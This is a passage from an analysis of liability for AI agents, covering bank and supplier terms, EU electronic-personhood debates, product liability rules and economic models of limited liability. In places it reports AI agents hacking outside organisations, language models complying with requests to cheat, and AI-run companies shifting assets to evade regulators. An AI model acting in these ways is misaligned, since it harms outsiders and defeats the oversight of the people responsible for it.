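Companies have a stronger case when the customer has agreed in advance to bear the loss. American banks began adding such terms for AI agents in the autumn of 2026. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of the risk from "rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Two weeks later, the bank changed its terms for customers who give these agents access anyway. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article,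 summarises the changes at JPMorgan and several other banks.

Companies that supply agents have similar terms. Anthropic makes users responsible for "all Actions" Claude takes on their behalf. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI has made users liable for transactions made by its personal agents, called Dots.

| Company | Date of terms | What the customer bears |
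|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October 2026 | All losses from giving an outside AI access, including from actions nobody intended |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | Everything the agent does, even beyond its authority, until the bank learns that its access has ended |
| Citi | November 2026 | Losses even if the AI tool leaks the customer's password or someone hacks it |
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | Transactions that a Dots agent makes |
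| Anthropic | In force in June 2026 | All actions that Claude takes for the user |

Suppose a customer's agent pays a fake invoice for $2,000. The bank treats the payment as the customer's own instruction, and the agent's supplier says its terms also make the customer responsible. Both companies can blame the customer without claiming that the agent is a person, or even autonomous.

The banks have a reasonable case because they did not choose the agent, and a Wells Fargo spokesperson told *American Banker* that customers can withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot see it. The suppliers' case is weaker, because they can test and change the agent and their customers can't. Loyal Agents, a project that wants suppliers to accept duties of loyalty and care, surveyed four consumer AI products and found that all of them left the risk with the user and that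 paying for a subscription made little difference.

However, these terms do not bind strangers such as Nadia, the baker whose shop an agent reported as closed. A bank's terms also don't protect the agent's developer from claims by the bank's customer.

A company also cannot contract out of consumer protection law. The terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo apply only as far as the law allows, and American law forbids banks from making customers waive their rights over electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen bank card within two business days generally loses no more than $50 to the thief. But this cap does not cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, has warned that customers who use agents may lose the protection. Colliander notes that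 no court or regulator has decided whether they do.

Personhood might leave the customer worse off here. The federal regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so it is unclear whether the exception covers someone who shares a password with software. If agents became persons under the regulation, banks could more easily argue that it does. But banks can already argue that the customer made the payment and the agent was only a tool. A regulator could settle the question in favour of either side without deciding what an agent is.

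### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a less deliberate way of shifting blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers.

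One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, misread the situation and stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blame the crash on pilot error, although the automation had left the pilots to take over without warning in conditions they were least prepared to handle.

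A later accident shows that blame and compensation can fall on different parties. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised Vasquez's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and weak safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had reached a settlement with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

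Vasquez was partly responsible, since watching the road was the job. The case still suggests that blaming an operator does little to protect a company from compensation claims, because victims have little reason to sue an employee when they can sue the employer. Bank customers who use AI agents are more exposed. They have no employer to bear the liability, and as the marketing professor Kacy Kim told *Wired*, they approve goals rather than individual clicks.

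### Experiments on blame and delegation

Giving a machine a goal instead of exact instructions also seems to make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to lie, only 12–16% chose full honesty.

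In other studies, participants wrote instructions for either a human or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models for more cheating, but the models were much more likely than the humans to obey a request to cheat outright. Safeguards made the models less likely to comply but usually did not stop them entirely. Although the stakes were small and the experiments did not test liability, they suggest a problem for legal rules that depend on what a person knew or intended, because a deployer who only set a profit target can more easily deny having wanted the resulting fraud.

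Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Participants wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states and doubted that punishment would deter them or give them what they deserved. Participants were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which an agent would need to pay a fine or damages.

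The evidence is less clear on whether blaming the AI helps the company. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. The researchers attributed this to people not seeing algorithms as prejudiced. A company could therefore benefit from using an algorithm even if no one sees the algorithm as a wrongdoer.

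Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who attributed a more human-like mind to an AI blamed it more. They blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone involved, but not when they rated each party separately.

None of these studies shows what a court would do. The participants read short descriptions, whereas judges must apply legal rules and give reasons. The tribunal in Moffatt's case needed only a few sentences to reject the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The results are more relevant to American juries, although jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and decide together.

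Joo's two ways of asking the question have legal counterparts. Under some rules, each wrongdoer is liable for the victim's whole loss, so adding an AI agent as a defendant would not reduce its developer's liability. But in many American states, juries divide fault into percentages, and a defendant may have to pay only its own share. If a jury in such a state put a victim's loss at $100,000 and assigned 30% of the fault to an AI agent with no money, the developer could owe at most $70,000, and the victim would not recover the other $30,000.

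## Electronic persons and liability rules in the European Union

In 2016, the European Parliament took up the idea that a robot could be made to pay for the harm it causes, and in 2020 it dropped the idea. Since then, the debate in the European Union has been about which companies should pay, for which losses, and how much a victim should have to prove.

### From Delvaux's draft to the 2017 resolution

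The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted such a request on robots, the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016). She had much the same worry as Matthias about machines that learn from experience, and thought existing law would not cover all the harm they did. One option in her draft was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for any damage they caused.

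Two other passages in the draft would have done more to protect companies. According to one, the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be. The other was a suggestion to limit the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users if the robot had a compensation fund. The size of the fund would cap claims for damaged property but not for injuries. If a warehouse robot with a €100,000 fund started a fire that destroyed €300,000 of a neighbour's stock, the neighbour could recover only €100,000, but a passer-by hurt in the fire could still claim in full. The cap did not depend on the robot being a legal person.

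Before it voted on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament changed the draft's passage on responsibility and removed the electronic person's "specific rights". The adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) states that a robot's greater autonomy or longer training makes its trainer more responsible, and that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". Paragraph 59(f) asked the Commission to consider, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

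That was the last of several options in paragraph 59, all of which the Commission was to study:

| Option | Could a victim sue the robot? | Who would pay? | Would anyone else stay liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | No | The producer's or owner's insurer | Yes |
| A fund for uninsured harm | No | The fund | Yes |
| Limited liability for those who pay into a fund or jointly insure | No | The fund or insurer | Only up to a limit |
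| Electronic person | Yes | The robot, from an unspecified source | Not specified |

The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Paragraph 59(f), on electronic persons, had much less support. A motion to delete it failed by 313 votes to 285, as recorded in the Polish edition of the day's minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). The Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's recommendations, but it had to give reasons if it refused, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

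Some coverage made the idea sound more definite than it was. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes a status that would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. Paragraph 59(f) contains no such shift, although Delvaux's original passage on autonomy suggested something similar. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* describes the report more fairly, as raising questions about liability without claiming that electronic personhood was the best answer. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports that Delvaux told the Parliament that robots were not humans and would not be treated as such.

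Her draft was tougher on companies than the final text in one respect, because it made strict liability the general rule. Victims would have had to prove only the damage and its cause. The Parliament instead asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which focuses on whoever is best able to reduce the risk.

### Testing the objections

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups and advises EU lawmakers, opposed any legal status for robots or AI. It saw an unacceptable risk of moral hazard, because makers would have less reason to prevent harm if liability moved from them to the robot.

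This argument is right if the robot's liability replaces the maker's, but it is weak if victims can still sue the maker. The incentive to build safer robots also depends on how companies pay into a fund. The Parliament had suggested that contributors might pay a one-off fee when a robot went on sale. If careful and careless makers paid the same fee, and the fund capped what they owed, a maker would save nothing on property claims by building a safer robot. Insurance would preserve more of the incentive if premiums rose after accidents.

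The committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, because it thought a human being was always ultimately responsible for a company. This is too strong, since the House of Lords refused to make Salomon pay his boot company's debts even though he controlled it.

A bigger protest came in April 2018, while the Commission was preparing its AI strategy. Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, wrote an open letter against electronic persons because she feared the strategy would include them, as she explained in SIDO's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*. More than 150 experts had signed the letter when Euronews (2018) reported on it, and RENFORCE Blog (2018) counted 257 signatories by 8 June.

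The letter argued that no existing model of personhood would suit a robot. According to the passage that Gizmodo quotes, a robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. UP Magazine reports that the letter also ruled out the status of a company, since a company needs human beings to represent and direct it. The third model was the trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit. The letter rejected it partly because a trust still needs a human trustee.

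A legal person can have liabilities without having every right a human has. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, for example, is a legal person with liabilities but no salary. This is inconsistent with the argument from human rights, which depends on personhood being all or nothing. An electronic person might still gain some rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of legal persons as well as human beings, so an electronic person might try to invoke it against a government that confiscated its funds.

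The argument about companies identified a real gap in the proposal, since paragraph 59(f) does not specify who would act for a robot in court or manage its money. But a legislature could require every electronic person to have a human representative, as legislatures do for companies and rivers. This requirement would also answer the letter's point about trusts, though it would not make the representative pay the robot's debts.

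The signatories also thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, an objection that is weaker now given what AI agents can do. Their objection that the Parliament wrongly assumed it would be impossible to hold humans liable remains more convincing, since animal keepers can already be held strictly liable for harm their animals cause.

Robot makers didn't want electronic persons either. According to Fortune (2016), Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering association, said that they might arrive in 50 years but not in 10, and that the framework would be bureaucratic and stunt the industry. Companies might have been more welcoming if they had expected a valuable liability shield. But their opposition is only weak evidence that they didn't expect one, because they may have objected to the compulsory insurance and register of robots in the same draft.

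### The expert group and the Parliament's reversal

The Commission did not propose electronic persons. In November 2019 an expert group it had set up on liability and new technologies reported that autonomous systems did not need to be legal persons for liability purposes. The experts thought that even harm from a fully autonomous system generally came from risks that existing people or organisations were responsible for. Where it didn't, they thought it better to impose new duties on existing people and organisations than to create a new kind of legal person.

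Their best argument was about compensation. If a self-driving car, rather than its operator, is liable for an accident, the victims get paid only if somebody has insured the car or given it assets. If the car has too little to pay them, they will try to recover the rest from whoever benefits from the car, and courts will have to decide when to pierce the "electronic veil" and allow this. If the car can pay as much as existing law would give them, making it a person has changed nothing important.

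This argument works well when the car has a solvent operator. It is weaker for the agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine, which keeps running after its owner dies, because its victims may have nobody else to sue. The group considered only liability and took no position on other questions, such as whether an AI could sit on a company's board.

Instead of personhood, the experts recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could cause significant harm in public places. They also recommended that anyone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper be liable for it as they would be for the helper, which would close the gap in vicarious liability. They suggested judging the machine against a human helper until machines outperform humans at the task, and against other available machines after that.

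On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament passed a resolution that called it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, and Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, had led the work. The resolution said the harm AI systems cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Even if nobody could trace the harm to a particular decision, it said, the law could still hold liable the people who created, maintained or controlled the risk.

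The Parliament attached a draft law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they could prove that they were not at fault, and could not escape liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

But the draft also capped strict liability at €2 million for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a high-risk system. If an accident injured five people and each had losses of €1 million, they would get €400,000 each under the draft, though they could still bring claims under other laws, such as product liability law. The 2017 resolution, which had proposed studying electronic personhood, opposed special limits on compensation for injuries caused by robots. In this respect, the draft gave operators more protection than the resolution did, even though Parliament had since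 rejected electronic personhood.

### What the new product liability rules do

The Commission never proposed the Parliament's draft unchanged. The main law the EU did pass, Directive 2024/2853, replaces its 1985 product liability rules. It treats software, including AI that customers use over the internet, as a product. The main exception is free and open-source software not supplied as part of a business.

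Under the directive, a company that develops an AI agent or sells it under its own brand counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the company is liable without fault for the injuries a defect causes, and that it cannot exclude this liability by contract. The maker of a defective component is liable too, which could include the developer of the model inside an agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

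Suppose a café in Lyon uses an AI agent that orders the wrong descaler, and the chemical burns a customer's throat. She would still have to prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, so she would first have to persuade a court that ordering a dangerous chemical was a safety failure and not just a bad purchase.

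The directive would then help her with the evidence. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, such as test results and records of what the agent did, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the agent was defective if the company refuses, if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If she proves a defect that typically causes this kind of injury, the court presumes that the defect caused hers.

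A further presumption applies if technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or its effect after disclosure. She then only has to show that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The company might also blame the barista who ran the chemical through the coffee machine. But under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the customer. The same rule would apply if the agent were a legal person and the company blamed it. The result could be different in American states where juries divide fault into percentages.

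Personhood could still create one loophole. The directive defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person, so an AI agent with legal personhood that sold software it had written could itself be the manufacturer. The people behind the agent might then escape liability, unless they had commissioned the software or put their name on it, which would make them manufacturers too.

The more important limits concern the losses covered:

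| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A burned throat, and wages lost because of it | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A laptop used both at home and at work | Yes |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes |
| A company's customer records | No |
| Money an agent sends to a fraudster | No |
| Trade a bakery loses after an agent reports it as closed | No |

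Only human beings can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. Nadia would therefore get nothing even if her bakery were in Lyon. As ActuIA points out, the directive also would not help JPMorgan Chase's customers recover money they lose through an agent.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A country that misses the deadline could leave victims worse off, because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and a victim who was still worse off might be able to sue the state for missing the deadline.

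### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It left national law to decide which kinds of loss could be compensated, and businesses as well as individuals could have used it. A bakery in France, for example, could have relied on it when claiming for purely financial loss, because French law, unlike English law, has no general rule against compensation for such loss.

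Under the proposal, courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would presume that it had broken the duty of care at issue. Courts could also presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The French Nadia would have to show that the software company broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent, and that she lost business because of the false report. She would not have to prove exactly how poor testing led the agent to report her bakery as closed. For AI that was not high-risk, a court could presume the link only if it considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

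The proposal would have been a modest reform, because a careful company would still have owed nothing and it left strict liability for a later review.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Baeyaert also points to resistance from companies that feared lawsuits and constraints on innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

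The AI Liability Directive, which the EU withdrew in 2025, would have made fault easier to prove against humans and companies. Baeyaert sees the withdrawal as a turn away from ideas like electronic personhood, but the proposal did not concern personhood, which the Parliament had already rejected in 2020.

Civil society groups objected at once. CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) accepted that the proposal could be better but asked the Commission to start work immediately on new rules that would make compensation fairer and simpler to obtain.

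### The split in autumn 2026

The Parliament returned to AI liability after AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026. Stanciuc reports that in the summer OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. On 22 October, the parties that usually support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed openly about what to do.

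Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger, saying that if one exploded at home, people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety, parts of which were not yet in force.

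Kokalari's argument is a better response to calls for more safety rules than to calls for compensation. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the victim. A breach can still help someone who sues under the new product liability rules, because breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume a defect. The breach is much less help to a business that has lost money or data.

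The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, lists Voss alongside van Sparrentak and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei as members who have spoken about gaps in the law. Voss, who led the 2020 resolution, has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

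Uuk is mainly concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that harm outsiders. The product liability rules fit such cases poorly because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. If a test agent wiped a business's customer records, the claim would also be harder to bring because the victim would be a company and the data would be for professional use.

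Bringing back the 2022 proposal, as Agius Saliba wants, would fill only part of this gap. The business could sue without showing that the agent had reached the market, but it would still have to prove that the developer or tester was at fault. It might also be unable to use the proposal's disclosure rules, which covered only high-risk AI. Van Sparrentak's plan addresses testing directly, but how much it would help depends on whether developers would have to pay for all harm their tests cause or only for harm they carelessly failed to prevent.

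## How AI personhood would shield owners and developers

A legislature that made AI agents legal persons would have to decide whether an agent's liability replaces that of its owners and developers or is added to it. Replacement would shield owners and developers by law, because victims could sue only the agent. If the agent's liability were added to theirs, owners and developers would remain liable, although the addition could still make claims against them harder to win.

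### Replaced and added liability

Suppose a delivery company has an AI agent that charges its electric vans overnight. The company has $50 million and puts another $1 million in the agent's name. The company carelessly ignores warnings about the agent. The agent then overcharges a battery, starting a fire that destroys $10 million of the neighbours' property.

| | Can the neighbours sue the agent? | What can the agent pay? | Is the company liable? | What the neighbours collect |
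|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is not a person | No | Nothing | Yes | $10 million |
| Its liability replaces the company's | Yes | $1 million | No | $1 million |
| Its liability is added to the company's | Yes | $1 million | Yes | $10 million |

If the company had been careful, the neighbours would get nothing today in a country where deployers pay only for their own carelessness. If the agent were liable for its own mistakes, they would get its $1 million under either design. They would get the other $9 million only if the company also answered for the agent's debts, as the partners in a Scottish firm do, and limited liability would prevent that.

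Some supporters of AI personhood leave open whether an agent's liability would add to the liability of those it acts for or replace it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must be able to hold AI agents accountable "either in addition to or instead of" the people they act for. They compare an agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage, and say it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. This is a good argument for adding the agent's liability, but it does not support replacing the liability of those it acts for, because the employee's guilt would not excuse Wal-Mart if its managers had hired him carelessly.

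### Why added liability could still weaken a claim

Mukherjee and Chang observe that injury law is designed for harm caused either by a tool that somebody controls or by a person who is liable in their own right, and that today's AI agents fit neither description. Personhood would put them in the second group. A claim against the delivery company would then look like a claim about somebody else's wrong, which courts treat more cautiously.

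In negligence, another person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. The company could argue that the agent's decision to keep charging the battery broke the chain. The argument should usually fail, because the company was supposed to guard against bad decisions by the agent, but the neighbours would have to pay lawyers to defeat it.

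The agent's money could also lead victims to accept poor settlements. If the agent offers $1 million within a month and a lawsuit against the company would take four years, neighbours who need to rebuild may accept the offer and give up the rest of their claims. In American states where juries divide fault into percentages, victims could lose whatever share a jury assigned to an agent with no money.

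No court has yet dealt with an AI person, so these are inferences from how courts treat human wrongdoers. A legislature could prevent most of the damage by making the company liable for anything the agent fails to pay.

### An owner with little to lose

Economists were studying this kind of shield long before AI agents existed. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled people who might cause more harm than they could pay for. He pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as though it were $30,000.

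Let x be what an owner spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, L the loss if an accident happens, and A the assets the owner could lose. Society does best if the owner chooses the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

An owner who is strictly liable but cannot lose more than A will instead minimise:

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

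where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two. In Shavell's model, A is everything the owner has. With limited liability, A is only what the owner put into the agent, so a company with $50 million can choose to have $1 million at stake.

Suppose more testing and an independent cut-off switch would cost the delivery company $100,000 a year and reduce the yearly probability of a $10 million fire from 2% to 0.5%. The lower risk is worth $150,000 a year to society (1.5% of $10 million), but only $15,000 to an owner with $1 million at stake.

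| Owner's stake | Expected yearly cost without care | Expected yearly cost with care | Does the owner take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $105,000 | No |
| $5 million | $100,000 | $125,000 | No |
| About $6.7 million | $133,000 | $133,000 | Indifferent |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

Under a negligence rule, an owner who takes care owes nothing after a fire, so care becomes worthwhile at a lower stake than under strict liability, $5 million. Shavell proved that negligence has this advantage in his model, which treats care as effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) points out that the comparison depends on that assumption, since an owner who spends money on care has less left to lose. In this example, treating care as money lowers the threshold under strict liability only from $6.67 million to $6.63 million. A bigger problem is that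 the model assumes courts can tell whether the owner was careful, which may be difficult with an AI agent.

Shielded owners will also use agents whose expected harm exceeds the savings. If the agent saves the company $50,000 a year compared with a human night manager, a company with $1 million at stake gains $30,000 a year after subtracting its own expected losses from fires, while its neighbours can expect to lose $180,000 a year.

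The company would not voluntarily buy $10 million of liability cover, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the neighbours. A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer could check for the cut-off switch, it would charge about $50,000 with the switch and $200,000 without it, so the company would install one. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way and the company would take no care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that minimum asset requirements may undesirably shut out businesses with few assets. A careful company with $1 million could easily pay for the $50,000 of harm it should expect to cause each year, but it would fail a rule that required $10 million in assets.

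### Deployers who split their agents

In November 2026 Claudio Zucca, who works at the European Investment Bank, applied similar reasoning to AI persons. The abstract of his paper, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), begins with the point that owners could create them cheaply. An owner could divide one activity among many entities that each hold very little capital.

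Suppose the delivery company has 100 depots and the law requires $100,000 of capital for each. (The figures here and below are illustrations, not Zucca's.) If a single agent runs all the depots, $10 million is available to pay for any fire, and the company buys the cut-off switches. If each depot has its own agent, the company still puts up $10 million, but it loses only $100,000 when one depot burns. A switch then saves the company $1,500 a year and costs $100,000. Putting five depots under each agent would raise the company's loss to $500,000, but the neighbours would still bear 95% of the damage. Zucca likewise concludes that owners keep most of the shield even when each entity covers a few units.

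Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would split their businesses into separate legal entities on a large scale. They expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage it, and note that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a phone company has much less to gain from splitting than a business that regularly injures strangers, such as a New York taxi fleet.

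Owners could also move money after an accident. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against AI personhood partly because of what companies run entirely by AI might do. They describe a group of such companies that responds to regulators by moving its assets to sister companies and creating new entities to hold them, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, but only after someone finds the money.

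### What would protect the developer

Limited liability protects an entity's owners, and the developer usually won't own the delivery company's agent. A developer would need a different shield.

The simplest way for AI personhood to shield owners and developers would be a statute that made the agent liable instead of anyone else. A vaguer statute might have a similar effect for developers if a court decided that a legal person cannot be a defective product. Companies are legal persons that people buy and sell, but nobody brings a product liability claim against the founder of a badly designed one. People harmed by an agent could reply that the model inside it was still a product, and a careful legislature would say so in the statute.

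A law could also give AI systems more rights and duties as they become more autonomous. Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, warns that this would shield developers from liability for their most autonomous systems. A forum post, *Examining Batenka's [sic] Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, gives the example of a developer who is liable if a chatbot tells a user how to take down a power grid, but not if a more autonomous model takes down the grid by itself. Developers would therefore have a reason to release the more autonomous model.

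Banteka would reverse the scale, giving more autonomous systems fewer rights and duties. According to the post, the developer would then be liable for the autonomous attack but not for the chatbot's advice. That seems too generous to the developer, which may have known that its chatbot gave dangerous advice. Another question in the post is who would pay if the developer were bankrupt, unknown or itself an AI. Both scales are based on the assumption that a developer loses whatever liability its AI gains. A legislature would need neither scale if it made the AI liable in addition to the developer.

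### One defect in a thousand agents

A developer may lose little when its model fails, even without a legal shield. Zucca also argues that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once.

Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that holds $1 million, and each agent has a 0.4% chance a year of causing a $10 million fire. If the fires are unrelated, there will be about four in a typical year and very rarely more than a dozen, so an insurer can plan for them. If they all come from one defect in the model, most years will have no fires, but each year there is a 0.4% chance of 1,000 fires that cost $10 billion in total, of which the agents could pay $1 billion.

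The developer is best placed to find and fix such a defect, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the resulting harm. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells investors the right to the repayments. The bank knows the most about the loans but loses little if they go bad, and the developer is in the same position. The victims resemble senior investors, who lose money only once the capital ranked below theirs has run out. Unlike the neighbours of a van depot, however, investors can offer a lower price for a risky bundle.

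Regulators generally make whoever sells such a bundle keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca notes that this rule serves a different purpose, but uses it to show how much more an AI developer would have to keep. Suppose better testing would cost the developer $20 million a year and cut the chance of the shared failure from 0.4% to 0.1%, preventing $30 million of expected harm. If the developer were liable for 5% of the $9 billion that the agents cannot pay, testing would reduce its expected liability by only $1.35 million, so it would skip the tests. If it were liable for the whole $9 billion, the reduction would be $27 million, and it would run them.

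Zucca concludes that efficient care requires the developer to bear nearly all the loss that deployers cannot pay. He thinks the developer must bear the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work, presumably because deployers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre similarly want developers of opaque agents to carry more liability. Their paper also calls for AI decisions that people can read in court.

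A capital requirement might not solve the problem. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. If a regulator held the developer to the same standard, the developer might not have to hold any capital against a failure with a 0.4% chance of happening in a year. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would then not reduce the capital it needed.

Zucca still thinks limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with efficient care. The law would have to add together the liability of all entities under common control, which would undo the advantage of splitting the depots. Developers would have to be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would also have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create, as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

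The condition on developers prevents the agent's liability from replacing theirs. It would also be hard to meet, because few developers could set aside $9 billion, and a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the companies that use the model.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would keep developers liable by more conventional means. It treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. It also voids contracts that pass the developer's liability to other businesses, and lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. The bill also rejects AI personhood, but these rules would work just as well if the agent were a legal person.

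### The Tin Council's creditors

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, gave the best-known warning that people would use AI persons to avoid liability. They also feared that AI persons with nobody in charge would violate people's rights with impunity.

Their main example of the first danger is the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of governments used to manage the world tin market. The Council ran up large debts and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued the governments. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the governments owed nothing, because the creditors' contracts were with the Council. The judges found no existing rule that made the member governments liable.

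No statute had expressly given the governments limited liability, but they got much the same protection because no rule made them pay. If a legislature made AI agents legal persons without mentioning their owners, a court might protect the owners for the same reason.

The Tin Council decision would help a developer much less if the neighbours of a burnt depot sued. The Council's creditors were mostly banks and metal traders that had chosen to deal with it, whereas the neighbours would be suing the developer over its own carelessness.

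Having money doesn't make a legal person accountable either. The United Nations has been able to bring claims as a legal person since 1949, but Bryson and colleagues note that there is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. They worry that an AI person could be sued but be unable to pay. Its creators might have to fund it, but once that money ran out, a victim would have nothing to collect. Courts can imprison a human wrongdoer who has no money, and they can sometimes pierce a company's veil to reach its owners, but neither remedy would work against an AI that nobody directs.

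Bryson and colleagues conclude that AI should never become a legal person. Their examples support a weaker conclusion, that a legislature should not make an AI a legal person without deciding who pays its debts and how victims can sue. They concede that very careful planning might produce ways to hold an AI person accountable, but doubt the benefits would justify the risk.

### Limited liability as a spur to investment

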